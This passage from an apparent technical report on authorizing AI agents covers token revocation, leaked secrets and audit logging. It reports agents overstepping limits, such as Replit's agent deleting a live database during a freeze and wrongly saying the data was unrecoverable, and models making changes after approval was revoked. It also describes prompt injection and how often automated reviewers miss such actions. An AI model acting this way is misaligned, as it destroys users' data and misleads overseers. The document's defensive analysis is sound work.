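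The table gives the longest time a revoked token can still work. The times are based on one minute of combined clock error and tolerance, a five-minute cache, and ten seconds for a revocation notice to arrive and take effect. These values are illustrative, and real systems vary widely.

| Method | 15-minute token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | 16 minutes | 90 days and 1 minute |
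| Introspection at every call | Until the next call | Until the next call |
| Introspection with a five-minute cache | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Pushed notice that arrives | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Pushed notice that never arrives | 16 minutes | 90 days and 1 minute |

At 2 calls a second, a thief could still make about 20 calls before a revocation notice takes effect, 600 before the cache entry expires, or 1,920 before the 15-minute token stops working. Keeping tokens short-lived matters even where notices are in use, because expiry is the only limit left if a notice gets lost or the database never subscribed.

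All these times hold only if the database checks the token on every command. A database that checks it only when the agent opens a connection may accept commands on that connection long after the token has expired. The operator then has to close the connection as well, and the agent may be halfway through changing the table, which is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder saw in 1975.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid a recipient to use a cached token or decision once it has been notified that the token or decision was revoked. They require the recipient to act "without undue delay" but set no time limit. Okta, which sells identity systems, claims in a blog post that its product spreads a revocation in less than a second, but it presents no measurements. The claimed time starts when someone orders the revocation, and noticing the misuse beforehand can take far longer.

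Often nobody revokes leaked keys, passwords and other secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company found 28.65 million new leaked secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026 it also retested secrets from 2022 that it had confirmed as working at the time. More than 64% still worked, at least three years after they leaked. A year earlier the figure was nearly 70%. These figures come from a vendor that sells tools for finding and managing such secrets.

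Secrets leaked more recently are more likely to still be valid. A chart on GitGuardian's website puts the share at 66% for secrets leaked in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If these groups are comparable, most owners who replace a leaked key do so fairly soon, and those who don't replace it soon rarely do so later. GitGuardian says this is because teams fear breaking a running system. The percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test against the service that issued them, so they may not hold for private passwords and custom keys. They are still strong evidence for automatic expiry, because an expired token is harmless even if its owner never hears about the leak.

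### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025, thieves took data from many of Drift's customers by using stolen copies of these tokens, not through any error by the chat agent.

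Google's investigators published the main account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They report that the misuse began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but some of these may not have lost data.

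Salesloft confirmed that the intruders already had access to its development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott. Okta says the intruders stole the tokens after this initial access, and that many of the tokens were months old. It argues that their long life was the real weakness.

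Okta is only partly right. Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. Shorter-lived refresh tokens might have helped. If the thieves had taken their last copies on 30 June and every refresh token had expired after 30 days, the copies would have been useless by 8 August. But a website's chat agent has to stay connected all year, so either each customer would have had to reapprove the connection every month, or Drift would have renewed the refresh tokens automatically, and then a thief might have renewed them too.

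Narrower scope would have reduced the losses, as it did for email. The thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues report that they could open only the few Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. In Salesforce, they read customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases. A customer that used Drift only to collect sales enquiries could probably have denied it access to support cases, but one that used it for support could not.

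Revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last date Google gives for it. Spreading the revocation in one second instead of ten minutes would have changed almost nothing. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft, in its 20 August notice, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August and two days later advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

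Those days mattered because the thieves were looking for more credentials, which Larsen and colleagues judge was their main purpose. They searched the copied data for cloud access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable these credentials, so each customer had to find the exposed ones in its own records and replace them. A password that an employee had pasted into a support case could give a thief access to a system that Drift had never been connected to.

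### Credentials outside the grant

What an agent can do depends on every credential it can reach, whether or not anyone meant it to use them. If G is the set of actions in the grant, and C₁ to Cₙ are the sets allowed by the other credentials within reach, the agent's real permissions are

G ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

The symbol ∪ means that the sets add together, so the old administrator key would cancel every limit in the repair agent's grant.

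Extra credentials reach an agent in several ways. Developers leave them in configuration files and scripts. An operating system passes each program it starts a set of environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords. An agent that runs under the engineer's account can open any file she can, including the saved logins of her other tools.

In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Revoking a key at the service disables every copy, including the seven or so that would remain if someone only deleted it from one configuration file.

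The counts on GitGuardian's website imply that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but its full report gives about 30%. The machines are not a random sample, because all of them had installed a compromised package. 59% were machines that build and deploy software automatically rather than developers' laptops. GitGuardian considers its totals conservative because the malicious software did not search agents' memory folders or code editors' caches. Some owners may also have replaced their keys between the theft and the test, which would lower the number of secrets that still worked.

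Setting up an agent can itself expose secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put a key directly into the file. The count excludes files on private machines, but an agent on such a machine might be able to read the keys in them.

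Agents also write credentials into code. GitGuardian compared public code changes that name Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as a co-author with changes by people alone. Over 2025, the co-authored changes leaked secrets at about twice the general rate, though by December the two rates were about the same. The co-authored changes were also larger for much of the year, so each had more room for a mistake. A person still decides whether to publish such a change, so the comparison does not separate the agent's errors from the developer's.

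Teams can reduce this risk by keeping extra credentials out of the agent's reach. Besides using a broker and a separate account, a team can start the agent with no environment variables. It can also block network access to services the task does not need, so that the agent cannot use a forgotten key to reach them. Searching the machine for secrets also helps, but a single missed secret could still give the agent access it should not have.

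### Two databases that agents deleted

PocketOS lost its database through a credential of this kind. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written before the data was recovered, that someone at the company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane did not know that the token could also delete storage volumes.

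Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab points to project and environment limits, which answer part of this complaint, but they restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. The only option he lists with finer permissions was for outside applications acting for a user.

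If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that environment would still have covered the live database, and one limited to the testing environment could not have changed the domains. A token limited to managing domains would have served its purpose and prevented the deletion.

A shorter lifetime would probably have prevented the deletion as well. Adding a domain takes minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would most likely have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry works well against forgotten credentials, but it would not have helped if the agent had found the token while it was still valid.

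Expiry has no such role in the incident at Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications for users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

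The agent already had access to the live database for its work, so it did not need to find an old key. If its permission had lasted only 15 minutes, Replit would presumably have renewed it for as long as Lemkin kept working. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. According to SaaStr, users also could plan changes with the agent only where it was able to destroy data. Read-only access to the live database would have prevented the deletion.

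The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Masad then announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads from a read-only copy of it.

Some of the agent's changes still reach production when the user publishes the application. If the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit then removes it from the live one too. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for approval. The agent's scope no longer includes the live table, but a user who approves the wrong change can still lose the column and its data.

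## Matching permission to the exact action

An agent that has only the permissions its task requires can still use them for something nobody asked for. Norm Hardy described an early case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a directory where it kept usage statistics. The same directory contained the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change that file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses authority from one party to serve another.

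Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. The compiler took only a file name from its user, but an agent reads whole documents, and any sentence in them might change its next call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email. The email contains an instruction to forward all the user's files to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The mail server accepts the call because the agent's token is genuine, has not expired and covers sending mail.

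The same paper proposes that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A mail server can check who will receive the files, but it cannot check by itself whether such a user asked to send them, because the request looks the same either way.

### Checking the arguments

A scope such as "send email" covers every recipient. Whether a particular email does harm depends on the call's arguments, such as the address, text and attachment. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly point out that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payment service does not limit which payments it can make.

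In the database repair, the scope `reporting_table.alter` lets the agent add a missing column, but also drop a column full of orders. The engineer cannot approve one exact change at the start because the agent has not yet worked out which change the repair needs. The change therefore has to be checked partway through the task, either by a person or against a written policy.

A policy might let the agent send files only to company addresses, or add columns but not drop them. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic checks on 282 workflows involving high-risk actions. Progent, which applies written privilege rules, let through 11% of the unauthorised first actions. PACT, which tracks where each argument came from, let through 1.4%. The researchers were promoting their own system, although it mainly addresses a different weakness.

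A policy gives consistent answers no matter how many calls it checks, but its author has to foresee the situations it will cover. A person can notice that a request makes no sense for the task. CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses both a policy and human judgment. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) says that CaMeL tracks where data came from and asks the user to confirm any call that violates its policy.

How well a person judges an agent's request depends partly on what the prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

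| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

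### Approval through the authorization server

Suppose the repair agent concludes that it must drop a column. The authorization server can use step-up approval, withholding a token for this action until the engineer confirms the request. The agent can ask for her confirmation through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol. It sends its request to the authorization server, which contacts the engineer through a separate channel, such as a notification from an authenticator app on her phone. If she approves the request there, the server issues the token.

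Many agents display an "Allow" button in their own window. Under Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS draft, the agent must not treat a click on that button as sufficient authorization by itself, and it should turn the click into an approval at the authorization server before it uses protected data. The database cannot observe the click, so it would have to rely on the agent's report of one, and a faulty or hijacked agent could send that report when nobody had clicked.

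Kasselman and colleagues admit that CIBA is not a perfect fit for this use. Only the client, in this case the agent, can start the exchange, which they say does not suit confirmations that become necessary partway through a task. The approval is also only as specific as the notification. If the engineer's phone shows only "Database repair requests write access", she is approving a broad scope and may not realise that the repair will delete a column.

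### Approval fatigue

People who approve requests all day stop reading them closely. For a long time, Claude Code asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. The August article also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so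 they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description rejected 45% of the harmful requests. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that half of all requests in this study were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's test, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

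Some users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any command.

### Plans, risk tiers and automated reviewers

Batching several actions into one request reduces the number of decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of single permission requests, so they seem to give plans more thought. But a plan is less exact, because an engineer who approves "correct the reporting table" has not seen the command that will do it.

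Risk tiers reserve review for actions that can do serious damage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode has three tiers. The first allows tools that only read or search. The second allows changes to files inside the project, because developers can review and undo them with version control. The third sends most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, to an automated reviewer.

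Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this reviewer in March. It is a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions planted in tool results do not reach it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

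In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. A human approver can also mistake a vague request for permission to run a specific, destructive command.

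In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that the testers stopped. That leaves 110 dangerous commands that got past both. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because a week later the company made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

Other evidence in the August article is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, users chose the mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In a separate test, none of an outside company's 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded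 when the latest Claude models ran with no extra safeguards, so this test is weak evidence about the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the action no longer matches the approval

Careful approval does not help if the software then does something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products, each describing a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one case, the approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments, and in another, an approval for one machine also worked on a different one.

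In the other five, something changed after the approval. For instance, someone could rewrite an approved script before it ran, or a queued action would still run after its owner had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

Popular toolkits for building agents leave the same gap open. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit do not reread the approval or the state of outside systems when an approved call runs. Wu and colleagues call the gap between authorization and execution "a major safety and security problem" in the title of a 2026 paper.

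Some designs, such as Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026), aim to make the action match what the person saw. According to Wang, the design shows the approver every security-relevant fact that its analysis can extract. If it cannot classify an action, it marks the action as high-risk or impossible to inspect. Its guarantee therefore depends on how much the analysis can detect. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison of related systems, Weng's design requires an exact match but does not state that the approval must still be in force. An earlier proposal by Santos-Grueiro, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), requires the host to check the call, its protected fields and its effect against the same action.

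### Checking authority at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro's later proposal, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check to the moment when the change becomes permanent. Suppose the engineer has approved dropping one column from the reporting table, provided a backup finishes first. Before making the change permanent, the database must confirm five things.

| Condition | In the repair |
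|---|---|
| A live grant | The engineer has not withdrawn her approval |
| Current facts | The table still has the structure it had when she approved |
| Completed dependencies | The backup has finished |
| A match to the exact effect | The command drops this column of this table and does nothing else |
| A permitted path | Nobody has cancelled this task or replaced it with another |

The database has to check all five conditions in the same indivisible step as the write. It can lock the relevant records, check the conditions, make the change and then release the lock, so that nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, a check just before the write stopped changes whose approval had already gone, but when the owner withdrew the approval after that check, the change went through in all 15 runs.

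A single approval must also meet all five conditions. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of a support ticket that is now at version 8. Approval 3 was never revoked, but it was given for version 7. Approval 4 was given for version 8 and later revoked, so neither approval permits the change.

| Question | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
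| Is the ticket still at the approved version? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Does it authorise the change? | No | No | It appears to |

A service that checks separately for any live approval and any statement about the current version will find both and make the change, even though nobody has a live approval for changing version 8. Every statement it relied on is genuine, but it wrongly lets different approvals satisfy different conditions. It should require a single approval that satisfies them all. Santos-Grueiro enforces this by making each signed statement name the approval it belongs to. He found this error only in cases he constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

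An agent may hold several approvals for the same action, but it needs only one complete approval. If one manager withdraws consent but another has separately approved exactly this change, the change can go ahead. Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate gathers the signed statements and selects a complete approval. The service that makes the change verifies that approval during the write.

### What agents do when their authority changes

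Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and instructed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. There were three arrangements: the agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model had 36 runs under each arrangement, and the table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task without authority.

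| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The figures for Fable cover only the runs that Anthropic's service answered. Across the whole study, the service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under its cybersecurity rules, which also block harmless security work. The remaining runs are a selected group, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

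Without a signal, an agent's ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, unauthorised completions ranged from 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13 for Gemma. A notice helped every model, but Qwen still failed 15 times, 12 of them because it sent the write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

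Benchmarks can score these failures as successes. Santos-Grueiro ran three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and revoked the approval just before the first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the test's official scoring gave full credit each time because it checks only the final state of the database.

In another experiment, agents used OpenHands to fix a bug, test the code and publish it. In 12 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, and the publishing service did not check for that permission. The agents published anyway in all 12, with code that passed its tests. In another 12 such runs, the service did check, and it blocked publication to production every time. The agents then published to a staging area in 11 of them, as their instructions allowed, and stopped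 in one. Gemma and Qwen rarely finished the tasks, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

An agent's own change can make an approval out of date. In a LangChain test, all five models grouped two changes that a person had approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain made the second change every time. With commit-time authorization, the service refused it every time. This rule is so strict that it also blocked three or four harmless changes from each model because somebody had edited a part of the ticket that the agent never read.

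CommitGate's initial check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authorization program's. The whole process, including the approval and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

### Assumptions and reservations

Santos-Grueiro proved the central properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that the services issuing approvals and other statements are honest and give every approval a unique identifier. They also assume that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the policy doesn't require a backup, the database will drop the column without one. Every protected change also has to pass through the check, so an old administrator key that gives direct access to the table would bypass it.

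The database can lock its own records, but it cannot lock an approval held by another organisation or service. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permission that works once, for one exact change, within a short time. The approval service issues it after checking that the approval is live, and the database uses it up in the same step as the write.

If the engineer withdraws her approval after the service has issued the reservation, the database can still accept it. The longest delay between issue and use is

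τ + 2ε

where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the most that either service's clock can differ from the true time. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the change could happen up to 10.002 seconds after issue. Stopping it immediately would require a way to revoke reservations, or the two services would have to coordinate every write.

Shorter reservations reduce this risk but may expire before the agent can use them. In a test on one cloud machine with 16 simultaneous requests for different targets, 95.5% finished within 100 milliseconds, and all finished when given one second. When all 16 requests had the same target, only one succeeded, even with longer reservations, because its write changed the version the others depended on.

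### One approval used twice

Commit-time authorization does not by itself limit how often an agent uses an approval. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who confirms a single $500 transfer. The agent makes the transfer with a single-use token, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent treats the transfer as failed and requests authorization again. If the authorization server has recorded only that the old token is spent, it may issue a new one, and the user pays $500 twice.

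Agents often repeat requests in this way. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was unclear, and agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 46% after a timeout.

The CapLease system keeps a permanent record of the user's confirmation, the exact action and the number of times the agent may perform it. A repeated request maps to the same record, whatever token comes with it. Before each call, CapLease marks one permitted use as taken and attaches a fixed identifier. If the agent has to retry a bank transfer, it sends the same identifier, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of making another transfer. A bank that ignores the identifier could still make the transfer twice.

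CapLease prevented all the duplicates in the tests, and so did an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records. The permanent record is therefore what prevents duplicates, regardless of the token's format. The system also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent requests it missed fell from 13.9% to 0.9%.

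### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A support agent may need to read any customer's record, because any customer can ask for help. Reading one record is harmless, but an agent that reads 500 in an afternoon has in effect exported them. Each read can have a valid token, a current approval and correct arguments, so a check applied to each call separately will accept all 500.

A budget limits the total number of records an agent can read under a grant. If the grant allows 50, the database refuses the fifty-first. But an agent that receives ten such grants, or starts ten sub-agents with a budget each, can still read 500. The count therefore has to cover everything done for the same person or with the same data, and it has to measure records rather than calls.

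A rate limit controls how fast an agent can read records. At one record a minute, reading 500 takes eight hours and 20 minutes, which gives somebody time to notice. The limit does not stop a thief who is willing to wait, and one low enough to prevent any export may also prevent the legitimate month-end report, which requires reading every record.

CapLease has budgets, and sub-agents draw on the budget of the agent that started them. Xu and colleagues found no overruns in 7,896 tests. But CapLease counts repetitions of the same action with the same arguments, so 500 reads of different customers would count as 500 separate actions. Commit-time authorization could refuse them only if the policy required checking a running total.

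Even a few permitted actions can combine to cause harm. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to read the invoices, write reports and email the auditor, and the final request doesn't show what the file contains. Neither a budget nor a list of approved recipients would prevent this.

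Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the two main unresolved problems in authorization for agents. They distinguish between a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where information came from and where it can go. Permissions depend mainly on the first record, but detecting combined effects requires the second, which has to follow information through every tool the agent uses. Somebody must also decide in advance which combinations are harmful, which is difficult because an export and a month-end report may consist of exactly the same reads.

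Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that follows information in this way. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as containing everything the agent used to make it, so the auditor's report inherits the restriction on the invoices. In tests with two small models, each facing 120 attacks, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

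The monitor detected 95% of violations that were visible in a single call and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Its detection rate for the second kind fell to 20% without its memory of those steps, and to 64% when some of the records from the agent's tools were missing.

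## What a unified log records and how it is assembled

A monitor that follows information through a task needs records from every tool the agent used, and so does an engineer who later investigates what the agent changed. Each system records only its own part of the task, so a unified log has to combine these records.

### The repair in its records

In the database repair, the chat software creates the first record when the engineer types her request. It stores her words, her login and the time, and gives the task a correlation identifier. After she approves the access, the authorization server records its decision. The agent's software then records the change the model proposes. The database records the command it received, whether it allowed the command and whether the change succeeded. Finally, the agent's software records the result.

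Three of these records might look like this, in an invented and shortened form:

```
{"id": "auth-31", "corr": "7c1e5a90", "time": "2026-11-10T09:00:00Z",
 "source": "authorization server", "grant": "g-208",
 "agent": "db-repair", "subject": "engineer-417",
 "scope": "reporting_table.alter", "decision": "token issued"}

{"id": "call-12", "parent": "auth-31", "corr": "7c1e5a90",
 "time": "2026-11-10T09:21:40Z", "source": "agent software",
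 "tool": "change_column_type",
 "args": {"column": "order_total", "new_type": "decimal"}}

{"id": "db-88", "parent": "call-12", "corr": "7c1e5a90",
 "time": "2026-11-10T09:21:38Z", "source": "reporting database",
 "grant": "g-208", "agent": "db-repair", "subject": "engineer-417",
 "command": "change order_total to decimal",
 "decision": "allowed", "result": "completed"}
```

All three records have the same `corr` value, so a search for `7c1e5a90` finds all of them. The `parent` field identifies the record that led to the current one. The records show that engineer 417 let the agent alter the reporting table, that the agent asked to change the type of one column, and that the database reported making this change. They cannot rule out other changes, because a search finds only what some system recorded.

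Now suppose the engineer had two repairs running at once through the same agent, and each ended by rerunning the nightly job. One rerun copied every order twice. Without correlation identifiers, the job's log contains two identical entries a few seconds apart, both from the repair agent on behalf of engineer 417. Nobody can tell which request led to the bad rerun, which grant covered it, or what the agent had read beforehand. An investigator can match entries by time, but when tasks overlap, the nearest entry may belong to the other task.

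In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through a similar loss in an invented teaching case. A firm's agent emails documents, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it goes out. For one email, the agent's log contains neither a correlation identifier nor a reference to a grant, and the authorization server has lost its log for that hour. Their verdict is "undecidable" because the approval may have existed even though it is missing from the records, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

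A correlation identifier groups the steps of one task, which may not match everything an agent did under one permission. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate the difference with an agent that holds two delegations at once. Its log contains six actions in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, spread over two traces (a trace is the set of steps triggered by a single request). They argue that the log fits two ways of dividing the actions between the delegations, by trace and by tool.

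The example has a small mistake. All three Drive actions are in one trace and everything else is in the other, so the two divisions are the same. The argument still holds with a different division, because the agent could have posted its Slack message under either delegation and the log would look identical.

Mishra and Sharad, who work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis, also give a proof, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumption that the records do not state the delegation. The remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts, as the `grant` field does above. A session number is a poor substitute, because retries can create several sessions under one delegation and sub-agents start sessions of their own. Even a delegation identifier needs rules about who may create one and what its absence means. Without them, a blank field might mean that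 nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to record the delegation.

### The minimum fields, and the one they leave out

Kasselman and colleagues list seven items that audit events must record.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | Shows which agent acted, based on its credential and not on a name it supplied |
| Delegated subject, if there is one | Shows for which person or system the agent acted |
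| Resource or tool | Lets an investigator find everything that touched the reporting table |
| Requested action and authorization decision | Captures refused attempts as well as permitted ones |
| Time and correlation identifier | Helps put events in order and joins them to records from other systems |
| Posture or risk state behind the decision | Explains why a server allowed a request at 09:00 and refused the same one at 09:30 |
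| Remediation or revocation, with its cause | Shows when access changed and why |

Services should log a token's identifier or a hash of the token instead of the token itself. This is existing OAuth advice, which Kasselman and colleagues repeat.

Zhao and colleagues point out that these items include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. The entry "send email" is the same whether the agent wrote to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper. In the repair, the entry "alter table" could mean that the agent widened a column or dropped one containing a year of orders. This gap matters most for checking approvals, because an auditor cannot compare what a person approved with what the agent did if the log leaves out the recipient or the column.

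*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells developers to record the parameters of tool calls along with inputs, outputs and outcomes. Example formats often omit these parameters. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample audit record with twelve fields, including the calling agent, the skill it used and the permissions it had, but none for the inputs.

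A log can record an argument without storing all of it. In the case by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log contains the recipient's address and a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The mail gateway calculates its own hash of the file it delivers, and the approval at the authorization server includes the same recipient and hash. If all three match, the auditor knows that the file the person approved is the file that left the firm. But the auditor can't tell from a hash what the file contained, so somebody has to keep a copy if anyone might need to know later.

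### Telling the agent from the person

An agent that logs in with an engineer's account leaves the same entries in the database's log as the engineer would by typing the commands herself. The network address may not distinguish the two either, because they often work on the same laptop.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the mail gateway records four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's own log records three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record does not show which of these happened, and the authorization server has no matching approval. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway also record which program sent each email.

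Separate identifiers for the agent and the person solve most of the problem. The repair token has them in `sub` and `client_id`, while Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that name the agent in a separate `act` (actor) field. Either works as long as the database copies both identifiers into its own log entry. Someone searching for everything engineer 417 did can then exclude what agents did for her.

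When an agent starts sub-agents, the record also needs the delegation chain, the sequence of parties through which the authority passed. For a sub-agent that searches the job's logs, the chain might be:

```
["engineer-417", "db-repair", "log-search"]
```

Each party adds its name to the end of the chain, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names. Without the chain, an investigator might know that `log-search` read a file but not which agent started it or for whom. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, warns against replacing this detail with a summary. If the main agent's log records only that "the agent decided", a reader can't tell whether the main agent made the decision or passed on a sub-agent's.

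One unreliable step makes the whole chain unreliable. Sweeney (2026), an engineer writing on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. Such a credential usually carries no signed record of the earlier steps, so the next service has to rely on what the caller reports about them. Separate identifiers also fail if the agent can access an engineer's saved login, because anything the agent does with that login appears under the engineer's name alone.

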